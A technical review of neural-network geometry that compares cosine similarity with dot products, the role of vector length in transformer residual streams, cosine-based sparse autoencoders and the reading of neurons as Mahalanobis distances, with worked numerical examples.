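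Including a bias in the cosine can bring the original problem back. Cosine is undefined when a vector is zero, so Luo and colleagues suggest adding a non-zero bias coordinate to both vectors. In our example, the weights become (−2, 0.6, 0.8) and the inputs become (1, 0.6, 0.8) and (1, 5, 0). Their cosines are −0.32 and 0.09, so after ReLU only the worse match activates the neuron. This happens because dividing w·x + b by two positive lengths can't change its sign, and the sign decides whether a ReLU neuron is active.

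Some transformers still use the same idea in their attention blocks. Attention compares a query vector for one token with key vectors for others, usually by dot product. The query's length scales every score equally, but a long key can score higher than a better aligned one. QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard length, and Naihin and Stambler list it among the kinds of normalisation being added to modern architectures.

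In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) kept vectors at unit length almost everywhere in a transformer. They rescaled the vectors in every weight matrix after each training step, and the hidden vector after each block's update. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that their normalisation is x / ||x||, without learned gains. The dot product of a hidden vector and a weight vector is then the cosine of the angle between them.

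Pure cosines are too small for predicting text, though. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. With 50,000 tokens, the most confident prediction cosines allow is a score of 1 for one token and −1 for all the others, and softmax would give the first token a probability of only about 0.015%. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore multiply each token's score by a learned scale, and they add similar scales inside the blocks.

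A token's scale is the same for every input, so the ranking of inputs by one token's score still depends only on the cosine. But in a ranking of tokens for one input, a token with a large scale can outrank one with a higher cosine. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, point out that the lengths of the output weight vectors have the same effect in an ordinary transformer. In an nGPT model with 8 billion parameters, the average scale rose through most of training, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

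The first nGPT models had up to 1 billion parameters. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that they needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than ordinary transformers, although in their early code each step took 60 to 80% longer at the two longer text lengths. The 2026 results are more modest but cover larger models of a different design, with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest reached the same loss as its unnormalised counterpart with about half the training text and about 6% overhead. Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule and did not test every component separately, so unit vectors may explain only part of the improvement. Faster training also doesn't show that individual neurons have become easier to interpret.

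Interpretability was the main aim of Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*. They scale the weights to length 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ||x|| · |cos θ|ᴮ · sgn(cos θ)

The last factor restores the sign of the cosine. With B = 1, the expression is an ordinary dot product with a unit-length weight vector. Larger values of B penalise poor alignment more heavily.

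| Score with w = (0.6, 0.8) | Input (0.6, 0.8) | Input (5, 0) | Input (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B-cos, B = 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 18 |
| B-cos, B = 4 | 1 | 0.65 | 6.5 |

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed ||x||, and it reaches that limit only when the input and weights are perfectly aligned. But the limit grows with the input's length. With a higher B, a badly aligned input has to be longer to produce a larger output than a well-aligned one, but for any fixed B, a sufficiently long one still does.

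Böhle and colleagues reduce this problem at the input by describing each pixel with six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of those values. A black pixel would otherwise have length 0 and contribute nothing to the dot product. With six numbers, black and white pixels both have length 1.73, and no pixel is shorter than 1.22.

The higher power also changes the weights that training finds. In a linear classifier, the best weights for one cluster of data depend on where the other class lies, much as Haufe's filters depend on the noise. In Böhle and colleagues' two-dimensional example, a large B made the score depend so heavily on alignment that the best weights pointed at the cluster itself, whichever class the unit had to distinguish it from. The weights then look like a template. Böhle and colleagues also found that B-cos units kept accuracy at a similar level in standard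 image classifiers.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the method to models that generate images from text. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, use it in networks that process graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. They report that accuracy fell slightly, but that the explanations matched the known causes of each label better than explanations from the other methods they tested.

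### Where cosine misleads

Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but it depends on where the origin is. Shifting two points by the same vector leaves the distance between them unchanged but can change their cosine similarity to almost any value.

| Change to both points | First point | Second point | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 0) | 0.6 | 4.47 |
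| Add 10 to every entry | (10.6, 10.8) | (15, 10) | 0.98 | 4.47 |
| Subtract their midpoint | (−2.2, 0.4) | (2.2, −0.4) | −1 | 4.47 |

The second row resembles a common situation in trained networks, called anisotropy, where all the vectors share a large component and point in roughly the same direction. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links anisotropy to whether cosine is reliable for comparing embeddings, the vectors that represent words or texts, and offers a simple check for any given model. ReLU layers have a related bias. Their activations are never negative, so the cosine between two activation vectors can't be negative either, however different the inputs.

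Centring can help, but its effect depends on which mean is subtracted. Luo and colleagues tested a version of cosine normalisation that subtracts the mean of each vector's own entries, and it lowered their error rates further. This would undo the addition of 10 to every entry, but not the addition of 10 to the first entry alone. Subtracting the average vector of the dataset would undo both.

A few large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. The vectors (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, although they have nothing in common outside the first coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such "rogue dimensions" in several language models. Some respond strongly to full stops or to the first position in a text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the words were. For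 tokens elsewhere in the text, the averages were 0.623 and 0.564.

RMSNorm's gains can shrink a rogue dimension before the next block receives it. With a gain of 0.01 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others, the cosine in the example falls from 0.9996 to 0.2. A researcher who computes cosines on the residual stream without applying the gains may therefore find two vectors nearly identical even though the next block receives clearly different ones.

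In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) also found that cosines from the language model BERT understated the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

For some learned embeddings, training doesn't determine the cosine at all, as Steck and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Suppose a system recommends films by taking the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector, and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 10 leaves all the recommendations unchanged. But the films' vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. Dividing the film entries by 10 and multiplying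 the user entries by 10 instead gives a cosine of −0.98, again with the same recommendations.

A hidden layer of ReLU neurons has the same freedom, since rescaling individual neurons changes the cosines between activation vectors but not the network's output. A penalty on large weights during training favours some scales over others, but it does not make the resulting cosines track similarity of meaning.

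## Does the network use the length of its internal vectors?

RMSNorm removes differences in length between residual stream vectors before each block receives them. Length can still affect the output, because the block adds its result to the original vector, not the normalised copy. Suppose the residual stream holds (1, 0) for one token and (10, 0) for another. The next block receives the same input for both, so it produces the same update, say (0, 1). The sums are (1, 1) and (10, 1), so the update turns the short vector by 45 degrees and the long one by about 6. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) makes this point and treats a vector's length as a measure of confidence.

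A vector's length can limit how far later blocks turn the vector, even if the length carries no information about the text. It would carry information if, for example, positive reviews produced longer vectors than negative ones. Researchers have looked for both effects.

### Swapping directions and lengths

Naihin and Stambler took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. In one test, they replaced the direction of one token's vector with the other's and kept its length. In a separate test, they replaced the length and kept the direction. They measured how much each swap changed the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Swapping directions changed the output 219 times more than swapping lengths, and the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560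 across the three layers.

Part of this gap arises because swapping directions usually moves a vector further than swapping lengths. If two vectors have lengths 100 and 110 and are at right angles, giving the first the direction of the second moves it by 141, but giving it the length of the second moves it by only 10. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that lengths are tightly concentrated in seven models from four families, so a swap between two ordinary tokens usually changes the length very little.

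In another test, Naihin and Stambler made much larger changes to the length, multiplying it by factors from 0.5 to 5. Replacing the direction with a random one still changed the output more, but only 2.2 times as much at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. These ratios are a better guide than 219. Randomizing the direction moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length, while multiplying the vector by 5 moves it by 4 times its length.

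In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either a vector's length or its direction, moving the vector exactly the same distance in both cases. For a vector of length 20, a move of 5 can be a 25% change in length or a rotation of about 14 degrees. They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small language model that uses LayerNorm. They measured the model's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, and how often it preferred sentences like "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs".

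| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Drop in grammar accuracy, length changed | Drop in grammar accuracy, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

For a move of 1, changing the vectors' directions raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing their lengths, but changing lengths harmed grammar more. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length records how deep a word lies in the sentence's grammatical structure, though the correlation they found was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. The grammar result is also odd because the model still chose the grammatical sentence in 88% of 200 pairs after a direction change of 5, even though that change raised its loss from 4.1 to 7.9,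 roughly the difference between choosing among 60 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 2,600.

Restoring the original LayerNorm outputs undid about 30% of the rise in loss caused by changing the vectors' lengths. LayerNorm removes a pure change in its input's length, so its outputs must have changed because the new lengths altered the direction of the vectors' sums, as in the example of (1, 1) and (10, 1).

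Whether direction or length matters more also depends on the model. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm too, changing directions again raised the loss far more than changing lengths did. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction of the same size. RMSNorm can't be the whole reason for the reversal, since direction mattered more in Qwen3-8B, which also uses it.

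### Looking for information in the length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to recognise truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some probes received the full residual stream vector, some only its direction and some only its length. The direction-only probes did almost as well as those with the full vector, while the length-only probes did little better than chance.

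They also found that vector lengths varied much more in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lengths are tightly concentrated in all these families. In Llama and Qwen, the vector for the first token of a prompt had an unusual length.

Length did affect how well the models predicted text during steering, a method that pushes internal vectors towards a concept's direction to change a model's behaviour. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated vectors to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept's direction, the models became much worse at predicting the target text. Making the rotated vectors 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the concept itself changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

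Their proposed explanation is that a vector of fixed length has less room for other information when the concept takes up so much of it. At a cosine of 0.7, the part perpendicular to the concept has 71% of the vector's original length, and the 20% increase in length raises this to 86%. But normalisation removes the increase before the next block, so it can only help through the sums that follow.

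Some networks without such normalisation store information in the length of their vectors. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a single vector forward. The smallest GRUs, with 48 or 64 numbers in that vector, learned to store each position in the sequence at a different scale.

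A simplified version of this code has two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). It multiplies the first symbol in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The sequence BAB becomes (0.1, 1.01). The largest entry identifies the first symbol as B. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the second symbol is A, and subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves the final B. The sequences A, AA and AAA become (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1.11, 0), vectors that differ only in length. Cosine similarity can't distinguish them, and RMSNorm would make them identical.

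The small GRUs learned only the scale-based code. Networks whose vectors had 128 or more numbers learned to store each position in its own set of directions, although their vectors were also compatible with the scale-based code.

### Massive activations

Large language models depend on a few extremely large activations that hold almost no information about the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them at the starting token and at full stops. Other tokens attend heavily to these tokens and receive nearly the same update from them whatever the text, so the massive activations work like a constant bias.

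*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting massive activations to zero severely damages a model's performance, while setting them to their average over many inputs does little harm. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their varying with the input. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

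A massive activation dominates a vector's direction as well as its length, as the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and RoBERTa do. The next block can therefore respond to the activation without receiving the vector's length.

### Sparse autoencoders that can ignore length

Most sparse autoencoders score features by dot product, so their activations depend on a length that the next block doesn't receive. An earlier forum post, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, had proposed adding normalisation to fix a different problem, the tendency of SAEs to underestimate how active a feature is. Naihin and Stambler let training decide how much length should count. Their encoder scores each feature as

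score = eᵇ · ||x||ᵃ · cos(x, w) + bias

Here x is the residual stream vector minus a learned centre, w is the feature's weight vector, and training sets both a and b. With a = 0, the length has no effect. With a = 1, the score is a dot product with a weight vector of fixed length. The factor eᵇ sets the overall scale, because cosines never exceed 1 but the SAE has to rebuild vectors with lengths of about 400 in deep layers. For w = (0.6, 0.8), leaving out the scale and bias, the scores are:

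| Value of a | Input (0.6, 0.8) | Input (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

An SAE also needs a rule for choosing which features stay active. Their SAE used BatchTopK, which ranks all the scores in a batch of tokens together and sets all but the highest to zero. It allowed an average of 80 active features per token, but a single token could have more.

For example, a batch might contain two tokens and allow two active features in total. The short token has length 1 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with two features, and the long token has length 5 and cosines of 0.5 and 0.4. The dot products are 0.9 and 0.3 for the short token and 2.5 and 2 for the long one, so both active features go to the long token. Ranking by cosine instead would give each token one. Features that are seldom selected also learn little, because training mainly updates active features.

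In the main experiment, Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They compared the standard score with two alternatives, one in which all features share a single value of *a* and one in which each feature has its own.

| | Standard | Shared a | Separate a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy with one feature | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
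| Learned a | None | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |
| Features rated interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

All three SAEs rebuilt the vectors about equally well, measured by variance explained. In the probing test, a classifier could use only the single most helpful feature to recognise, for example, a language or the topic of a news story. The cosine-based SAEs scored about 14 points higher on average over eight datasets. The gains were largest for recognising natural and programming languages, but a gain of about 9 points remained without those datasets.

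The features were no easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most, then tried to predict where the feature would activate in new texts. Only about a fifth of the features passed this test, whichever score the SAE used.

### Features that respond to long vectors

Naihin and Stambler argue that the standard SAE uses most of its features to detect length. They paired its features with those of the SAE with separate exponents if the two pointed in similar directions and had similar activations across tokens. This left 55,789 standard features without a partner. As a group, these activated 22 times more on the longest quarter of vectors than on the shortest quarter. For the unpaired features of the other SAE, the ratio was 4.7.

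Massive activations may cause much of this difference. The unpaired standard features tended to activate on vectors with an average length of 9,689, about 48 times the average for all tokens. If one vector is 48 times as long as another in the same direction, its dot product is 48 times as large, but with a = 0.258 its score is only 2.7 times as large before the bias. If a few extreme tokens cause most of the problem, leaving them out of the training data might help a standard SAE without changing how it calculates its score.

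On the longest quarter of vectors, the standard SAE's reconstructions were also 9.5 times too long. This is hard to reconcile with an overall variance explained of 0.77. Naihin and Stambler attribute the mismatch to dividing the errors by different variances, but such large errors on a quarter of the tokens should still make the overall figure much lower.

Long vectors also cause larger weight updates during training. To test whether this explained the difference in probing accuracy, Naihin and Stambler divided each vector's term in the standard SAE's loss by the vector's length, or by the length squared, so that long vectors counted less. With 50 million training tokens, accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively. The cosine-based SAE reached 0.648, so the larger updates explain little of the gap.

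Competition between tokens doesn't fully explain the cosine-based SAE's advantage either. Per-token TopK gives every token the same number of active features, so a long vector can't take places from others. Even then, the cosine-based SAE scored 0.802, against 0.731 for the standard one. Length still multiplies the activations of the chosen features, which may make it harder for a probe to separate two classes with a single threshold.

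About 92% of the standard SAE's features never activated in this test, compared with 6% for the cosine-based SAE. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to differences in the lengths of the weight vectors, but scaling them all to length 1 lowered the share of inactive features only to 80.5%. The same scaling brought the share to zero in a variant that ranks scores by absolute value.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason why features can stop responding. If μ is the average input vector, the part of a pre-activation that comes from the weights and input is

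w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is the same for every input. If it is −50 and the other term varies only between −5 and 5, the feature never activates unless a bias compensates. If it is +50, the feature has a high score on every input.

### Missing features or misleading scores

The standard SAE may have learned many useful directions that its dot products obscure. Naihin and Stambler tested this by changing the score of trained SAEs without changing their weights. Switching a standard SAE to the cosine-based score raised its probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with that score. Switching the cosine-based SAE to dot products lowered its accuracy to 0.698. Both switches worsened reconstruction, reducing the variance explained from about 0.71 to 0.60.

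This result weakens their claim that about 87% of the probing gap comes from features that the standard SAE never learns. They got that estimate by restricting both SAEs to the paired features, which shrank the gap from 14.9 to 2 points. But the pairing test can miss a direction that both SAEs have learned. For example, if three tokens have cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 with a feature and lengths of 1, 1 and 50, their dot products are 0.9, 0.1 and 10. The cosines and dot products come from the same weight vector, but their correlation is −0.33, below the 0.7 that the pairing test required.

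The SAEs did differ when Naihin and Stambler removed features to change the model's behaviour. Removing the 500 features that a probe found most useful for a concept had similar intended effects, 0.44 for the standard SAE and 0.37 for the cosine-based one. The unintended effects were much smaller for the cosine-based SAE, at 0.017 compared with 0.30. This is a practical reason to prefer the cosine-based SAE for removing a concept from a model, even if both SAEs have learned a direction for it.

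### What the learned exponent measures

No feature in the main comparison learned an exponent a above 0.5. Naihin and Stambler take this as evidence that length isn't useful, since training could have reached a = 1. But every exponent started at 0, and training may not have moved them far enough. Naihin and Stambler leave tests of other starting values to future work.

At layer 27, the average exponent in the SAE with separate values was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.113 after 50 million and 0.362 after 500 million, and may still have been rising. At layer 9, the average remained close to zero even after 500 million tokens.

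The exponent also depends on what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. The loss compares full vectors, including their lengths, so some information about length helps the SAE whether or not the language model uses it. When Naihin and Stambler normalised the vectors before comparing them, the learned exponent fell to about −0.4. The positive values in the main experiment are therefore weak evidence about whether the language model uses length.

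### Sentiment, shallow layers and LayerNorm

Sentiment was the one task on which the SAE with separate exponents did worse than the standard SAE, by 3.5 points. Naihin and Stambler also trained a version that ignores length when scoring features and restores it only when rebuilding the vector. In single training runs, the four SAEs had the following accuracies on Amazon reviews:

| SAE | Dependence on length | Sentiment accuracy |
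|---|---|---|
| Length restored after scoring | None | 0.795 |
| Separate a | 0.076 on average | 0.880 |
| Shared a | 0.258 | 0.924 |
| Standard | Full | 0.915 |

The two SAEs that depended least on length did worst, so some information about length seems to help a single feature identify sentiment. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that direction was enough to identify sentiment when a probe could use the whole vector, and that length alone was almost useless. The two studies used different models and datasets, so the results may not conflict. Length could also improve a particular SAE feature even if the language model doesn't use length to represent sentiment.

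Naihin and Stambler also tested whether cosine or the dot product better predicts a feature's effect on the model. They removed the feature's direction from the residual stream, measured the change in the output, and correlated that change with each score across tokens. In Qwen3-8B, cosine did better for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The test somewhat favours the dot product, because removing a direction moves the vector by exactly the size of its dot product with that direction. But cosine's advantage partly reflects differences between long and short vectors. Among vectors of similar length, cosine did better for only 40 to 70% of features.

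In Pythia-2.8B, which uses LayerNorm, the pattern reversed. Cosine did better for nearly all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm lets some information about length through when it subtracts the mean, but they describe the cause as an open question. Subtracting the mean can't explain how a pure change of length would get through, because LayerNorm also divides by the standard deviation.

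### How secure the result is

The cosine-based SAEs also did better in other models with RMSNorm. The gain in probing accuracy was 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it averaged 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 points.

The baseline also varied. Naihin and Stambler report three comparisons on the same layer of Qwen3-8B, with 50 million training tokens, the same number of features and the same average number of features active per token.

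| Comparison | Standard | Cosine-based | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different selection rules | 0.530 | 0.648 | 11.8 points |
| Changing the score after training | 0.694 | 0.766 | 7.2 points |
| Different numbers of active features | 0.731 | 0.816 | 8.5 points |

The cosine-based SAE was more accurate in every comparison, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The standard SAE's accuracy differed by 20 points between comparisons, which is more than the gain in any of them. Two of these standard SAEs also did better than the one that Naihin and Stambler trained on ten times as much text for the main experiment.

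The study was a spotlight paper at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference. Naihin and Stambler repeated the main comparison with three random seeds and released their code and trained SAEs, but no one else appears to have replicated the study. A standard SAE that other researchers had trained on the same model also reconstructed the longest vectors very badly, which is the closest thing to outside support.

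## The activation as a distance

On the distance reading, a long input can correctly have a larger pre-activation than an input that better matches the weights. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, for example, the input (0.6, 0.8) has a pre-activation of 1, and (5, 0) has a pre-activation of 3. These are the inputs' distances from the line where the pre-activation is zero.

### Distance to the zero surface

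The shortest path from an input to the zero surface runs parallel to the weight vector w, because moving at right angles to w doesn't change the pre-activation z. A step of −(z / ||w||²)w brings z to zero, so it ends on the surface. The length of this step, |z| / ||w||, is therefore the input's distance from the surface.

For the neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10, the input (4, 3) has z = 14. The shortest step from this input to the zero surface is −0.56 · (3, 4) = (−1.68, −2.24), which has length 2.8. It ends at (2.32, 0.76), which is on the surface because 3 · 2.32 + 4 · 0.76 = 10.

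An absolute-value neuron outputs this distance multiplied by ||w||, and geometry alone doesn't determine what the length of w should be. Oursland's first paper proposed measuring the distance in standard deviations of a cluster of data.

### From Mahalanobis distance to a neuron

A distance of 4 is large for a tight cluster and small for a wide one. Suppose a cluster has its mean at (3, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (7, 1) and (3, 5) both lie 4 units from the mean, but the first is 2 standard deviations away and the second is 8. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician who published it in 1936, counts in standard deviations:

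D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the cluster's mean, Σ is its covariance matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

Most clusters are tilted, so their coordinates are correlated. Every cluster nevertheless has a set of perpendicular directions, its principal axes, along which the correlations vanish. If vᵢ is a vector of length 1 along axis i and λᵢ is the variance along it, the squared distance splits into one term per axis:

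D(x)² = (v₁·(x − μ))² / λ₁ + (v₂·(x − μ))² / λ₂ + …

Oursland takes the square root of a single term, which is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean along one axis:

Dᵢ(x) = |λᵢ^(−1/2) vᵢᵀ(x − μ)|

Multiplying out the bracket, with W = λᵢ^(−1/2) vᵢᵀ and b = −Wμ, gives

Dᵢ(x) = |Wx + b|

which is the formula for an absolute-value neuron. For an axis with variance λ = 4 and mean μ = 3, the weight is W = 0.5 and the bias is b = −1.5. The input x = 3 gives 0, and x = 7 gives |3.5 − 1.5| = 2 standard deviations.

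The last equation of the derivation in Oursland's 2024 paper has |Wx − b|, but b already includes the minus sign, so it should be |Wx + b|. As written, the equation gives the mean a distance of |1.5 + 1.5| = 3 from itself instead of 0. The sign error doesn't affect the argument, and Oursland's later paper on implicit EM has the correct sign.

The axis with the smallest variance, along which the cluster's members differ least, gets the longest weight vector. In the cluster around (3, 1), the weight vector has length 0.5 along the wide axis and 2 along the narrow one.

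### What the identity leaves open

Any neuron fits this formula. For arbitrary w and b, v is w / ||w||, λ is 1 / ||w||², and μ can be any point on the zero surface. For example, the neuron |3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10| measures deviation along (0.6, 0.8) from a cluster with mean (2, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.2 in that direction. The same weights and bias also fit a cluster with mean (−2, 4), and even a neuron with random weights fits some cluster, though it may not exist in the data. The algebra therefore shows that a neuron can measure distance from a cluster, but whether a trained neuron's zero surface passes through the mean of a real cluster is an empirical question. Oursland expects that it does and acknowledges that his first paper contains no data.

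Batch normalisation gives a partial reason to expect it. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean pre-activation over a batch of training examples, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. With no shift, the zero surface passes through the mean of the batch. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) proves that, for given weights, this position minimises the total squared distance between the data and the surface. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to learned shifts. For ReLU, the surface then lies −β/γ standard deviations from the batch mean, whatever the neuron's original bias was.

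However, the mean of a batch may not be the mean of any cluster. Suppose half the inputs are cats near (4, 3) and half are dogs near (2, 1). With weights (3, 4), their dot products are about 24 and 10, with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 7. Batch normalisation with γ = 1 and no shift turns these into 1 and −1, so the zero surface runs halfway between the two groups and an absolute-value neuron outputs about 1 for both. A shift of β = 1 gives 2 and 0, which puts the surface on the dogs, while β = −1 puts it on the cats. In networks trained on digits and photographs, Qi and colleagues found that batch normalisation made zero surfaces cut through small neighbourhoods of the data more often. This is evidence that the surfaces lie close to the data, but it doesn't show that they run through the centres of clusters.

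Oursland's unfinished *Prototype Surfaces in Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a single absolute-value neuron on XOR, a task with four data points whose answer is "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. In all 250 runs, with various starting weights, the neuron solved the task, and its zero surface, where it outputs 0, passed through the two "false" points. This result follows from the choice of labels if "false" is coded as 0, as is usual, because any perfect solution must then output 0 at both points.

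A second limitation is that a single neuron outputs zero at many points besides the mean. The neuron |3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10| outputs zero at both (2, 1) and (−2, 4). A second neuron, |−4x₁ + 3x₂ + 5|, separates them by outputting 0 at the first point and 25 at the second. A later neuron that adds the two outputs gets zero only at (2, 1). Identifying a single point this way takes one neuron per input dimension, or 784 for a 28-by-28 image. Oursland's first paper leaves this combining to the next layer and doesn't compute the full distance.

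In the February 2025 paper, Oursland instead lets one surface pass through several prototypes. A line can pass through any two points in the plane, and a hyperplane in n dimensions through any n points, so a single neuron could have n cluster means on its zero surface. He concedes that recovering these prototypes is computationally intractable in high dimensions. The weights also don't determine the prototypes, since every pair of points on a line defines the same line.

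### Many sets of axes

Even a layer that measures a cluster's full Mahalanobis distance need not use its principal axes. Together, the weight vectors for all the axes whiten the cluster, which means that they give every direction a variance of 1 and remove all correlations. Rotating the whitened data changes neither property. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) therefore expresses every whitening matrix as

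W = QΣ^(−1/2)

where Q is any rotation or reflection.

For the cluster around (3, 1), the principal axes give the weight vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating the whitened data by 45 degrees changes them to (0.35, 1.41) and (0.35, −1.41), up to order and sign. For the input (7, 1), the first pair of absolute-value neurons outputs 2 and 0, and the second pair outputs 1.41 and 1.41. Both pairs combine to a distance of 2 despite their different outputs. The rotated weight vectors are about 152 degrees apart, so they aren't perpendicular.

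Oursland accepts this and thinks networks are unlikely to learn the exact principal components. He suggests constraining the weight vectors to be perpendicular. For a layer that whitens one cluster, this would single out the principal axes, provided all the variances differ. Without the constraint, the size of a single activation depends on an arbitrary rotation, even if the layer as a whole measures the distance correctly.

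The formula also fails in directions without variance. If a corner pixel is black in every image of a cluster, its variance is zero and its weight would have to be infinite. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) avoids this by adding a small number to the variances before whitening.

### ReLU as distance from a half-space

A ReLU neuron discards negative pre-activations, so a single one can't measure distance on both sides of its zero surface. Two can:

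|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

Two ReLU neurons can together compute the absolute value |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For z = −10, the first term is 0 and the second is 10. The two neurons need opposite weights and biases, and the next layer must give their outputs equal weight. Oursland claims that standard ReLU networks compute distances this way, but training doesn't necessarily produce such pairs. In his XOR project, two ReLU neurons with standard starting weights solved the task in only 58% of runs, although one absolute-value neuron had solved it in every run.

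Oursland has also proposed two ways of fitting a single ReLU neuron to a cluster. In the October 2024 paper, he reverses the sign of the pre-activation and shifts the bias by δ, the distance from the mean to the cluster's edge in standard deviations:

y = max(0, −Wx − b + δ)

In the November 2024 paper, Oursland puts the cluster on the side where ReLU outputs zero, with the zero surface at its edge. For the axis with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and with δ = 2, the outputs are:

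| Input x | Absolute value | ReLU, October 2024 | ReLU, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 (the mean) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The October paper calls its version comparable to the absolute value because both preserve information about positions inside the cluster. But that version outputs zero at one edge of the cluster and 2 at the mean, so zero doesn't mark the best match. The November version outputs zero for the whole cluster and everything to its left.

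The difficulty disappears if the prototype is the entire half-space where the neuron outputs zero, as in Oursland's 2026 paper. For every ReLU neuron, ReLU(z) / ||w|| is then exactly the distance from the input to that half-space, without any assumption about clusters.

Several neurons together can enclose a smaller region. On the same axis, max(0, x − 7) and max(0, −1 − x) are both zero only between −1 and 7, which is the cluster's range. Enclosing a region in n dimensions takes at least n + 1 half-spaces. Oursland also uses several directions to separate classes that share one unit's zero region, because the classes fall in a different order along each direction.

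### Distance from everything else

According to Oursland, a neuron that gives its largest outputs to cats measures how far an input is from everything that isn't a cat, so it isn't the counterexample to the distance reading that it seems to be. Suppose the data also contain rabbits near (−2, 4). The neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 then outputs 0 for dogs and rabbits and 14 for cats, so its output measures the distance from both dogs and rabbits.

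Oursland reads a large output for class *a* as "not (*b* or *c*)", or equivalently "not *b* and not *c*". He also introduces "anti-centres", points that represent the other classes as an ordinary centre represents the class itself. A neuron that responds strongly to its own class would place its zero surface near these anti-centres.

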